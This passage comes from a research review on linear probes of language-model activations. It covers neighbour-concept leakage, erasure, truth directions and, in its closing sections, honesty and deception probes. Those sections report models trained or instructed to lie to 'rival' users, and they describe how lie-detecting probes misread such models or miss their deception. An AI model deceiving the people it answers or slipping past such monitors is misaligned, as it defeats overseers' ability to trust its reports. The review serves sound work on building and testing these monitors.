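With equal classes and ρ = 0.9, β is 0.8 and the AUROC is 0.90. A high AUROC for the neighbour over the whole sample therefore doesn't indicate a fault. A score whose AUROC is below this ceiling may still depend on the neighbour within each class.

Conflict AUROC is the AUROC for the target on the examples where the target and the neighbour disagree. Here we compare the good-service, bad-food reviews (1.2 and 0.6) with the bad-service, good-food ones (0.8 and 0.2). Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the conflict AUROC is 0.75. A value below 0.5 means the score follows food more than service. A high value does not prove that the score measures only service. Bad food always comes with good service in these conflicting reviews, so a score that measured only bad food would reach 1. The measure is useful only alongside the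 ordinary AUROC.

The last measure requires edited texts:

shift = (average change in score under neighbour-only edits) / (average score at T = 1 − average score at T = 0)

A change counts as positive if the score moves in the direction of the neighbour value that accompanied T = 1 in the training data. The denominator comes from data with equal cells. In the table, the averages are 1.2 and 0.2, so the gap is 1.0. Now take one of the reviews and edit it, again with made-up scores:

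| Version | Text | Score | Change ÷ gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The waiter was friendly and quick, but the pasta was cold. | 0.60 | |
| Food edit | The waiter was friendly and quick, and the pasta was delicious. | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| Placebo edit | The server was friendly and quick, but the pasta was cold. | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Service edit | The waiter was rude and slow, and the pasta was cold. | −0.40 | 1.00 |

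The service edit lowers the score by the full gap, as it should. The food edit moves the score half as far as a change from bad to good service would, although the service has not changed. A real test averages over many pairs, so opposite changes can cancel. If a second food edit moved the score by −0.30, the average shift would be 0.10, but the average absolute shift would be 0.40. Researchers should therefore report both averages.

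Any edit moves a score slightly, so the absolute shift needs the placebo as a baseline. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, explains that a placebo is a setting where a real effect should be absent, so an effect that appears there must come from something else. Coston also offers a statistical test, which needs no edits, of whether an algorithm predicts its intended outcome with lower error than an outcome it should not predict. The test can catch a service score that is really a food score, but it is too lenient for scores that mix the two. For example, the score T + 0.5N from the start of the report would pass, because it predicts T perfectly and N only partly.

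Measuring leakage requires only labels, but a binary label holds the target concept only roughly fixed. Among reviewers who were happy with the service, those who loved the food may also describe the service more warmly, which would produce leakage even in a score that tracks only service. Comparing each text with an edited version of itself avoids this problem, as long as the edit changes only the neighbour concept.

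### Equal accuracy, unequal sensitivity

Klein applied these measures in four settings, using activations from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B averaged over the tokens of each text. Each setting had 70 standard extractors, ten at each of seven layers, and none used neighbour labels. The ten were the mean difference, logistic regression with five penalty strengths, and four versions of partial least squares, which builds a few directions from the covariance between activations and labels.

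An extractor counted as equivalent to the best one if a 90% interval for their difference in AUROC lay within ±0.01. The table gives the shifts of the equivalent extractors after training at ρ = 0.9.

| Target | Neighbour | Equivalent extractors (Qwen, Gemma) | Shift, Qwen | Shift, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | Opinion of its food | 9, 8 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
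| Surgeon or nurse, from a biography | Gender | 65, 61 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Negative product review | Negation words | 45, 60 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Negative product review | First-person words | 27, 49 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

With Qwen, the best service extractor had an AUROC of 0.966. But for some equally accurate extractors, rewriting only what a review said about the food moved the service score 83% of the way from one class to the other. Placebo edits produced median absolute shifts of 0.01 to 0.06.

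Accuracy also did not indicate which extractor to trust. Among competitive extractors, the rank correlation between AUROC and shift ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 and changed sign between settings. Edits to the target did not help either, because every accurate service extractor responded strongly to service edits, with shifts of 0.84 to 1.19, whether or not it also responded to food.

In the two product-review settings, a neighbour's correlation with the target in the training sample affects the probe more than their natural correlation does. Ordinarily, first-person words are about equally common in positive and negative reviews (68% and 66%), while negation is about twice as common in negative ones. When Klein resampled the data so that each neighbour matched the target 90% of the time, the median shift was 0.12 to 0.17 for first-person words and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. Negation would have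 had the larger effect if the probe picked up whatever naturally accompanies a concept.

Training at ρ = 0.5 removed most of the systematic effect. The signed shifts of the most accurate extractors then lay within ±0.08 for gender, negation and first-person words. For food, the shift fell to between 0.02 and 0.28 with Qwen, but the median absolute shift for individual reviews was still 0.25, compared with 0.06 for placebos.

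Balanced data cannot remove an overlap in the model's own representation. If a change of service moves the activation by u and a change of food moves it by v, the mean-difference score has a shift of

(u·v) / (u·u) = cos(u, v) × ‖v‖ / ‖u‖

For vectors of equal length at a cosine of 0.7, the shift is 0.7 even when the training data are balanced. In the restaurant reviews, the cosine ranged from 0.65 to 0.83, and this geometry predicted the mean difference's sensitivity to food with an average error of 0.11. The overlap affected logistic probes much less, as we would expect, because they are filters and can cancel a neighbour's effect.

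### When an edit changes more than the neighbour

The shift is reliable only if the edits are good. People wrote the restaurant edits, and a language model wrote the others. Klein had two language models judge every pair and kept only those that both accepted. Both models accepted 93% of the gender edits, 68% of the first-person edits, 58% of the negation edits and 41% of the food edits. According to human labels for the restaurant reviews, 94% of accepted pairs were correct, compared with 83% of all judged pairs, but the filter also rejected half of the correct pairs.

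Negation was the hardest neighbour to edit cleanly, because it is part of how people express an opinion. Replacing "not good" with "bad" removes a negation but also makes the criticism stronger. Two language models that had done none of the editing or judging rated 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits as wrong, including one that turned "one-of-a-kind" into "not ordinary". This may be why negation edits changed the scores by 0.07 to 0.09 in absolute terms at every training correlation, even at ρ = 0.5.

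The filter also affects the size of the measured shifts. For the most accurate service extractors with Qwen, the shifts ranged from 0.61 to 1.15 with all food edits and from 0.46 to 0.89 with only the accepted ones. The ranking of extractors changed little, so the edits are better for comparing directions than for measuring the exact shift of any one direction.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) offer a partial remedy in *RATE*. They studied reward models, which score a language model's answers, and used GPT-4o to rewrite texts so that one attribute changed. GPT-4o also corrected spelling mistakes. To measure the resulting error, they added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then tested whether starting with a vowel affected the reward, which it should not. Comparing originals with rewrites gave a false effect that grew with the number of typos. When they compared each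 rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, the typos were gone from both texts and the effect was near zero.

The same trick could work for neighbour edits, by changing the food from bad to good, changing it back, and comparing the two machine-written versions. But this assumes that the unwanted changes are the same in both directions. That is probably false for negation edits, because removing a negation tends to sharpen an opinion and adding one tends to soften it.

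### Repairing a direction that follows its neighbour

A simple repair is to choose a better extractor. Researchers usually pick the layer and penalty strength with the highest AUROC on development data. Klein instead picked the extractor with the highest conflict AUROC, which requires neighbour labels but no edited texts. Klein also tried including 35 probes trained after erasing the neighbour among the candidates. To erase it, Klein removed the average neighbour difference within each target class from the activations. The table gives the shifts of the chosen extractors, first for Qwen and then for Gemma.

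| Neighbour | Highest AUROC | Highest conflict AUROC | The same, with erased probes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.69, 0.41 | 0.54, 0.26 | 0.34, 0.11 |
| Gender | 0.22, 0.24 | 0.13, 0.14 | 0.03, 0.02 |
| Negation | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.03 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| First person | 0.17, 0.10 | 0.11, 0.08 | 0.07, 0.04 |

AUROC fell on average by at most 0.012 without erased probes and 0.007 with them. Choosing the probe with the lowest leakage instead was less reliable and raised the shift for negation. The drop in AUROC was larger in a fifth dataset, which contains online comments labelled for toxicity and has mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the neighbour. With Qwen, choosing an erased probe lowered the shift from 0.43 to 0.15 but also lowered AUROC by 0.034, because the neighbour helps to predict the label when the two are correlated. The shifts for this dataset are less certain because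 few of its edits passed the judges.

Erasing the neighbour within each target class gives a very different result from erasing it over all the data. In the earlier example, truth and likelihood each cause a one-unit shift, in perpendicular directions, and the two labels match 90% of the time. Likely statements are therefore more often true, and the average difference between likely and unlikely statements is (0.8, 1), with the truth axis first. An eraser such as LEACE, fitted on all statements, removes this vector. Any linear score that remains must be a multiple of (1, −0.8), which rises by 1 with truth and falls by 0.8 with likelihood. The original mean difference rose by 0.8 with likelihood, so the erasure has only reversed the sign of the error. Within the true statements, the difference between likely and unlikely ones is (0, 1), and removing that leaves a score that depends only on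 truth.

He and colleagues proved in general that if the target and the neighbour are correlated, no linear score can at once have equal averages in both neighbour groups, separate the target classes, and be unrelated to the neighbour within each target class. They tested the consequences on chest X-rays, with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) as the target and the tube doctors use to treat it as the neighbour. A linear probe on an image model's activations detected pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.907. Erasing the tube concept over all images lowered this to 0.731, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. Erasing it within each diagnosis gave 0.865.

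Both kinds of erasure left a similar amount of information about the tube among images with the same diagnosis. Given the diagnosis, a linear classifier detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.606 after the first and 0.624 after the second, down from 0.822. Within-class erasure is guaranteed only on the data used to fit it, and only about 100 training images had a tube but no pneumothorax. Language-model researchers will face the same difficulty whenever one of the four cells is nearly empty.

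Erasure also removes some of the target whenever the two directions overlap. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives the fraction of the target direction's squared length that remains as 1 − c², where c is the cosine between the two directions. The cosines between service and food range from 0.65 to 0.83, so between 58% and 31% remains. The AUROC can still stay high if the remaining part is large compared with the noise, which would explain the small drops in the table.

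Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, designed an eraser that leaves the covariance between the activations and the target unchanged. They proved that erasers that remove the same vectors lead to identical predictions when the probe is retrained without a regularization penalty, so their eraser has no advantage in that case. The choice between such erasers matters when the probe has a penalty or stays frozen, or when the erased activations go back into the language model.

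A researcher without neighbour labels could try a repair that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues outline for images. They trained a direction on false positives and subtracted the car direction's component along it. Roads and vegetation then became much less prominent in the visualisations. The subtraction may also remove real features of cars, and they note that adding the false positives to the training data as negative examples might work better.

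### Several concepts at once

A score that passes the test for one neighbour may still fail it for another. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore tested four concepts together in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using generated sentences labelled for voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They compared linear probes with several kinds of SAE in two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and varied how strongly one pair of concept values was correlated in the training data.

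Most SAE latents responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents, and a classifier generally needed about ten of them to reach its best performance. The probes' scores matched the true labels about equally well until the training correlation passed 0.5. However, accurate scores can still shift below that level. Klein found shifts of 0.15 to 0.54 for accurate service extractors at ρ = 0.7, which is a correlation of only 0.4.

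Mueller and colleagues then steered the latent that best matched each concept value and used probes on the final layer to see what changed. Their selectivity score is

selectivity = |change in the steered concept| / (sum of |changes| in the values of all other concepts)

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the SAE and the model. The denominator adds up seven to nine other values, such as "past tense" and "science", so at a selectivity of 0.25 each of them moved on average roughly half as much as the target. Steering with a latent that responds only to sentiment can therefore still change the tense or the subject area.

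Steering with two latents together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² of 0.98 or more), so these side effects come from each latent affecting several concepts, not from interference between latents. Some of the side effects may be due to the strength of the steering, because the main experiment set each latent to five times its highest normal activity, which could disturb the model in general.

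Steering can also have side effects that appear only on adversarial prompts. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), Goyal and Daumé steered models to stop refusing harmless requests. The models still refused openly harmful ones but became much more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Finding that edits don't change a score would not reveal this, so a direction meant for steering needs a separate test of its effects on neighbouring behaviours, including on adversarial prompts.

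## Separating truth from probability, plausibility and negation

The most obvious property to confuse with truth is the probability of the text. A language model learns by predicting the next token, so its activations have to carry a lot of information about how probable a text is, and true sentences are usually the more probable ones. To separate the two, researchers need sentences that are true but improbable, or probable but false.

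### Why a text predictor would represent truth

The log probability of a sentence is the sum of the log probabilities a model gives each token based on the tokens before it. People write "Paris is in France" far more often than "Paris is in Japan", so the true sentence usually gets the higher total. Marks and Tegmark drew the false countries in their city sentences at the same frequencies as the true ones, so that sentences ending in "China" would not be true more often than others. This removes the effect of common country names but leaves the association between a city and its own country.

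Representing truth can also help a model predict what comes next. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer network on data in which true statements appear alongside other true ones and false statements alongside false ones. If the network represents one statement as false, it can better predict that the next will be false too. The network first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false linearly, which lowered its prediction error.

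Truth and probability are therefore different quantities even in a model that only predicts text. Probability measures how expected the text so far was, and knowing whether that text is true helps to predict what follows. Representing both is useful to a model, and the two will be correlated.

### Likely text with no truth value

To vary probability without varying truth, Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-13B write 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens. They ended each passage with either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. The passages include a market report and a programming question, so the endings are not true or false.

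Probes trained on these passages did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability conflict, but they were accurate on Spanish translations, where true statements tend to be more probable. In negated translations, the correlation between truth and log probability is −0.89.

This is good evidence that a probability direction is a poor truth direction, but weaker evidence that a truth direction is independent of probability, because truth scores could still rise somewhat with probability among true statements. The passages also vary only how surprising the last token is, whereas the correlations concern whole sentences.

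In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, steering with the probability direction worked surprisingly well for making false translation claims look true, with an effect of 0.68. Its effect was only 0.27 for making true claims look false. The mean-difference direction from plain and negated city sentences scored 0.81 for false to true and 0.95 for true to false. Steering both ways separates the two directions better than steering from false to true alone.

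### Why probes fail on "not"

Marks and Tegmark report that Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that truth classifiers trained by Azaria and Mitchell did not generalise to statements containing the word "not". Negation is a useful test because it reverses the truth of a sentence without changing the association between its names.

Let A be 1 if the city and country belong together and 0 otherwise, and let N be 1 if the sentence contains "not". A city sentence is true when exactly one of A and N is 1. Now take any weighted sum aA + bN:

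| Sentence | True? | A | N | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | 1 | 0 | a |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | 0 | 1 | b |
| Paris is in Japan | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | No | 1 | 1 | a + b |

If sentences are scored only by association and the presence of "not", the true and false ones have the same average score, whatever the weights. A single direction that ranks both plain and negated sentences correctly must therefore use some other information. The directions in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained on plain and negated sentences about cities, passed such a test on negated translations. This is the best evidence that these directions do not simply measure probability, since the true sentences in the translation dataset tend to be the unlikely ones.

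### A general direction and one that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failures on negation with two directions. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then roughly

h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic. The general direction t_G has the same effect in both kinds of statement, while the effect of t_P reverses under negation. Affirmative statements therefore separate along t_G + t_P and negated ones along t_G − t_P. If all four combinations of truth and polarity are equally common, the best-fitting directions are

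t_G = (Δ_aff + Δ_neg) / 4

t_P = (Δ_aff − Δ_neg) / 4

where Δ_aff and Δ_neg are the mean differences between true and false statements of each kind.

The name "polarity direction" for t_P is questionable. In the city sentences, τp is +1 for both sentences about Paris and France and −1 for both about Paris and Japan, so it always matches A. Marks and Tegmark had suggested "close association" as a feature that predicts truth in plain sentences and its opposite in negated ones. Sentences about a city and its own country are also generally more probable, so these data cannot show whether t_P represents association, probability or an interaction of truth with negation.

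Suppose t_G and t_P are perpendicular. A mean-difference direction from affirmative statements then separates negated statements by an amount proportional to

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

It works if the general part is larger, fails if the two are equal and ranks negated statements backwards if t_P is larger.

### The answer changes with the layer

The balance between the two directions shifts as a statement passes through the model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* measured how much of the truth-related variance each one explains in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 and t_G about 0.1. If these shares stand for squared lengths, the affirmative and negated axes have a cosine of

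(0.1 − 0.38) / (0.1 + 0.38) = −0.58

so they point in largely opposite directions. This fits the AUROC near 0 that affirmative probes had on negated statements in layers 4 to 10. At layer 12 each direction explained about 0.33, which implies a cosine of 0. By layer 16, t_G explained more and t_P was fading, and in the middle layers the affirmative probes did generalise to negated statements.

Marks and Tegmark saw the same rotation in plots of LLaMA-2-13B. The axes for plain and negated city sentences pointed in opposite directions in early layers, then were at right angles, and finally aligned. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* concludes that the two-dimensional picture from Bürger and colleagues, who analysed layer 12, captures a transition rather than a permanent feature. However, the formula can describe every layer if the lengths of t_G and t_P vary.

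The layer may also explain part of a disagreement about what causes the failures. Bao and colleagues argue that the language model causes them, not the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. But they again counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, and they tested only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they chose layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong in the instruction-tuned version. Testing every layer would show how much of the trend with model size remains.

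An affirmative probe that recovers in the middle layers can still respond to association as well as truth. If ‖t_G‖² is four times ‖t_P‖² and there is little noise, the probe ranks negated statements almost perfectly, but its score still changes a quarter as much with association as with truth, a shift of 0.25 on the neighbour test's measure. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P from the mean difference, which removes this shift if t_G and t_P are perpendicular.

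Bürger and colleagues used affirmative and negated statements to build a lie detector that accounts for polarity. It was 94% accurate on simple statements. On 52 scenarios that were more realistic, in which the model itself produced the lies, it was 95% accurate, compared with 79% for logistic regression. In a public discussion of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger acknowledged that the general truth direction could still be a combination of other features, because nobody can test every change of text.

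### Claims that people used to believe

A sentence can sound plausible because people have long endorsed it, whether or not it is true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, separated endorsement from truth using 15 personas, including Thucydides, Darwin and a generic Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, Anthropic's Claude wrote 120 "era-believed" statements, which are false but would have been accepted by the persona, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. It also wrote 120 "era-false" statements that the persona would have rejected, on matching topics.

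A probe on Llama 3.3 70B distinguished the two kinds of false statement with 95.2% accuracy. Its direction had a cosine of −0.003 with the truth probe's direction, but a near-zero plain cosine is weak evidence by itself, as with other pairs of probes.

The truth probe's average scores are more informative. They were +0.41 for true statements that the era accepted, −1.10 for false statements that it believed and −0.97 for false statements that it rejected. The false statements that the era believed therefore scored 0.13 lower than those it rejected, about 9% of the gap between true and false. A probe that followed endorsement would have scored them higher. Among true statements, those the era accepted scored 0.24 higher than those it would have rejected, such as germ theory before the 1850s. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15), and the two groups of true statements were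 not matched by topic.

The second probe is harder to interpret. The instructions for era-false statements asked for fabricated events and long-debunked errors, while many era-believed statements are real theories from the past. So the probe might detect whether a claim has a history in print rather than whether the persona would endorse it. Sturgeon and colleagues also caution that their truth probe may track coherence or likelihood.

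The separation weakened when the model played a character. A persona prompt lowered the truth scores of every kind of statement, but it lowered era-believed ones less than era-false ones for all 15 personas. Some of this effect comes from the extra text in the prompt. When biographical facts about the persona replaced the persona prompt, the changes in score for the two kinds of statement differed by 0.88 at layer 30, compared with 0.67 for facts about other personas and 0.33 for encyclopaedia-style facts on unrelated topics. A truth score that ignores endorsement on bare statements may therefore track endorsement in role play.

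### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe with two labels has to place every statement somewhere between true and false, including statements the model has no information about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested this on 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used true and false claims about real cities, medicines and words, along with sentences about invented entities, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

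They gave standard probes a way to abstain, using conformal prediction, which returns the set of labels compatible with a chosen error rate. If the set did not contain exactly one label, the statement counted as neither true nor false. The probes still often labelled the invented claims true or false with confidence. An extreme truth score therefore doesn't show that the model has any information about a claim.

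Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then trained separate probes to pick out true, false and neither. The directions for true and false were not opposites, and they conclude that models do not place truth and falsehood at two ends of one axis. But their design could produce this result even if a single truth axis exists. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 2), where the second axis measures how unfamiliar the names are. Subtracting the average of the other two classes from each gives

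true: (1.5, −1)

false: (−1.5, −1)

These vectors have a cosine of −0.38, although truth varies along only one axis, because each direction also has to exclude the invented statements. This tilts both directions towards the negative end of the second axis. The invented statements use made-up names, so unfamiliar names are a neighbour concept for the "neither" class. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest testing statements about events after a model's training period, which could avoid made-up names.

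Their steering experiment gives some support to the general direction of Bürger and colleagues. They measured how much more each direction changed the probability of the correct ending than the probability of a random ending. The standardised effect was 0.41 for the general direction and 0.16 for a plain mean difference. The detector built on the general direction transferred poorly between their datasets, but its score was poor partly because it had to recognise a third class it was not trained on.

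### Grammaticality as a comparison

Grammatical sentences tend to be more probable than ungrammatical ones, just as true sentences tend to be more probable than false ones. Li and Kim's *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (2026) addresses this overlap with probability more directly than most studies of truth. They computed mean-difference probes from the activation at the final punctuation mark in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters.

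To separate grammar from probability, they trained probes on grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability would have learned to treat improbable sentences as grammatical. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model. This drop is small but not negligible, because the five best models averaged only 66.6% on English sentences, where guessing gives 50%.

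Plausibility had a similarly modest effect. Li and Kim trained probes on plausible sentences and tested them on implausible ones, both grammatical and ungrammatical, that break the rules about what a verb can apply to. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points on average and by 4.3 points in the most affected model. Because all the test sentences were implausible, this shows that the probes still separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but not that plausibility leaves their scores unchanged. Centring the activations could also hide a shift that affects all the sentences equally.

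Li and Kim found some overlap between grammar and other properties. Probes for grammar succeeded on 11% of tests with datasets about truth, plausibility and similar properties, compared with 56% of tests on other grammatical contrasts. Li and Kim then subtracted the part of each grammar direction that lay along the average direction for these other properties. The probes' performance barely changed, except in some small models. Subtracting the average of other grammar directions instead reduced performance to chance, so the method can remove a signal that affects performance.

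### Which rival explanations remain

| What a "truth" score might measure instead | Judgement | Models and layers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability alone | Ruled out for directions trained on plain and negated facts | Two LLaMA-2 models, at the layers tested |
| Association between names | Fits affirmative probes better than truth does in early layers | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layers 4 to 10 |
| A mixture of truth and probability | Open, because accuracy cannot detect it | All of the models |
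| What people of a past era believed | Unlikely for bare statements, open in role play | Llama 3.3 70B, mainly layers 30 and 56 |
| What people believe today | Open | All of the models |

The layer ranges apply only to simple facts. At layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained and tested on sums with one operation had an AUROC of only about 0.65, and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that arithmetic truth becomes readable in later layers. A layer that works for statements about cities may therefore be too early for other subjects.

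Li and Kim's training design would address the mixing of truth and probability if researchers applied it to true statements from the least probable fifth and false statements from the most probable fifth. They would also need to measure how much the score changes with probability among statements with the same truth value. Truth is harder to separate from today's beliefs, because the truth labels themselves come from current consensus. Researchers could test the two separately using popular misconceptions and well-established facts that most people reject, provided that the model has learned the facts.

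## Separating honesty from compliance with instructions

Honesty is a property of a speaker rather than a statement, so researchers usually extract honesty directions by contrasting prompts that ask for honesty with prompts that ask for lies. But the instruction, the requested answer and the truth of the model's reply all change together, so the direction could measure any of them.

What the prompt asks for and whether the reply is true together determine whether the reply obeys the prompt:

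| The prompt asks for | The reply is | The reply obeys |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | True | Yes |
| The truth | False | No |
| A lie | True | No |
| A lie | False | Yes |

If the model always obeys, its replies are true when it is told to tell the truth and false when it is told to lie. The truth of the reply is then aliased with the instruction, meaning that the data cannot separate the two. If every prompt asks for the truth, as when researchers place true and false statements after a request for a fact, every true reply obeys and every false one disobeys, so truth is aliased with obedience instead.

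The second kind of aliasing affects most existing lie detectors. In their compliance test, von Klinski and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B for sums such as 7 + 6 and specified a format for the answer, such as square brackets. They compared correct answers in the wrong format with wrong answers in the required format. All but one of the existing probes ranked the wrong answers as more honest, with AUROCs from 0.03 to 0.39. The exception reached 0.96 here but ranked every pair backwards in another of their tests. A probe trained on plain and negated facts had an AUROC of 0.07 here and 0.98 in the test where false answers were more probable, so the low probability of a badly formatted answer is unlikely to explain its failure.

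### A game with allies and rivals

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies aliasing in a game where every label is known. The system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the prompt changes which letter stands for 1 from trial to trial, so a probe that detects only the letter would not recover the bit. The probes read the activation just before the answer.

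Suppose we fit a truth probe on ally trials only, where the model is supposed to be truthful. The true bit and the prescribed answer are the same on every one of these trials, so a probe for either label is the same probe. Now score it on rival trials, where the prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the bit is 0. The AUROC for the prescribed answer then compares the same pairs of trials as the AUROC for truth, in the opposite order:

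AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth)

The two scores therefore sum to 1 for every model and layer. If a truth probe scores 0.006 on a model that has learned to deceive, the same probe scores 0.994 for the prescribed answer. It still ranks the trials by the bit almost perfectly, but in reverse, so the low score doesn't show that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

Jayabahu got this result with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model trained by reinforcement learning to lie to every rival. The AUROC at the final layer averaged 0.006 over three training runs. Probes fitted on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label, had an AUROC of 1.000 in all three runs. The table compares the two kinds of fitting on this and other models.

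| Model | Lies to rivals | Probe fitted on allies only | Probe fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instructed to lie | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, trained by reward | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

On ally trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so a probe fitted to those trials could be following either one. Only rival trials show which, because the two differ there, much as negated statements separate truth from association. Mistral had learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, so it "lied" about half the time, but its ally-fitted probe still ranked rival trials correctly by the true bit. The result also depends on the layer, because in the models where the ally-fitted probe failed, it had ranked rival trials perfectly at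 some earlier layers.

### Two probes that pass the same check

Good accuracy on held-out ally trials also does not show whether a probe tracks honesty or compliance with instructions. Jayabahu told Llama-3.1 8B to lie to rivals in 15 differently worded system prompts. Jayabahu fitted one truth probe on ally trials under a reference wording and kept it frozen, then fitted a new probe on the ally trials for each of the other 14 wordings. Under one of these wordings, the frozen and refitted probes both classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials the frozen probe's AUROC was 0.986 and the refitted probe's was 0.080.

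Across wordings, the refitted probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000 and the frozen probe from 0.875 to 1.000. The refitted probes scored 0.998 on one wording and 0.080 on another, although the model lied to rivals equally often under both, about 80% of the time. A researcher who refits the probe for every prompt could mistake these changes in the probe for changes in how the model represents truth. But frozen probes can also do worse than refitted ones. On a version of the game in which the model had to work out the bit, probes fitted on both roles in the original game scored as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu therefore recommends reporting both.

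The game has several limits:

- **Training size.** The probes fitted on both roles had about 700 training examples, twice as many as the ally-fitted ones, and Jayabahu ran no comparison at equal size. Too few examples would normally push an AUROC towards 0.5, however, and not towards 0.
- **A stated bit.** The prompt gives the bit, so the probe may read a retained copy of it. In the version without a stated bit, the model had to compare the lengths of two queues, for example. A probe fitted on both roles stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas it could read a stated bit by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying. But the model in that test lied to only 55% of rivals and answered 73% of allies correctly, and three attempts to train a reliable liar on this version failed.
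- **One-letter answers.** Nobody has tested the result on longer deceptive replies.
- **Labelled lies.** Fitting on rival trials requires examples of deception with known truth, which an overseer may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying.

The probe also does not show that the model uses the bit. Adding the probe's direction to the reward-trained Gemma model made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. Because the probe detects the true answer and not whether the model is lying, a monitor would have to compare the probe's output with the model's reply.

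### Deception probes built from instructions

Much of the recent work on detecting deception starts from a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, and the researchers insert the same factual statement as the model's reply to both prompts. They drop the last five tokens and train a logistic regression to predict which prompt the model was given. The probe had an AUROC above 0.96 on tests that included concealing insider trading. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found an error in how the released code set the alarm threshold. Correcting it lowered the share of deceptive replies detected at a 1% false-alarm rate from the reported 96% or more to 73%.

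The reply is the same under the honest and deceptive prompts, so the training data contain no difference between true and false replies, and the probe learns to recognise the instruction. Natarajan and colleagues interpret what the probe detects as the model's intent to deceive. They trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, layers and tokens, and the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.5% for the facts. This result is consistent with their interpretation, but also with a probe that responds to the wording of the instructions.

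Jayabahu tested whether a probe tracks lying when the prompt always asks for a lie. The probe had to separate replies that obeyed from replies that told the truth anyway. Only two of the five prompt wordings, each kept out of the probe's training data, produced enough truthful replies for this comparison. The AUROC at the final layer was 0.607 for one and 0.080 for the other. The probe's ranking of lies and truthful replies reversed between the two wordings, so its score is not a stable measure of lying.

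The general probe also raises false alarms on harmless text. Natarajan and colleagues found that it flagged many replies in which the model was writing fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer the model gave while playing a Boeing spokesperson whose job was to protect the company's reputation. A customer had asked whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. We would expect this false alarm from a score that follows the role's requirements, a problem that also arose with expectation-inverted lying. On one set of questions where a role or other pressure encourages the model to lie, the probe's AUROC was only 0.374.

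Natarajan and colleagues then wrote prompts for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as evasion, concealment and overt lies. The general probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets. The best single probe reached 0.721, and choosing the best specific probe for each dataset gave 0.797. The 0.797 is too high an estimate of performance on new data, because they picked each probe using the same data they scored it on. When they picked the best probe on one half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On artificial data where they knew the kind of deception in advance, the matching probe beat the general one in 12 of 16 cases.

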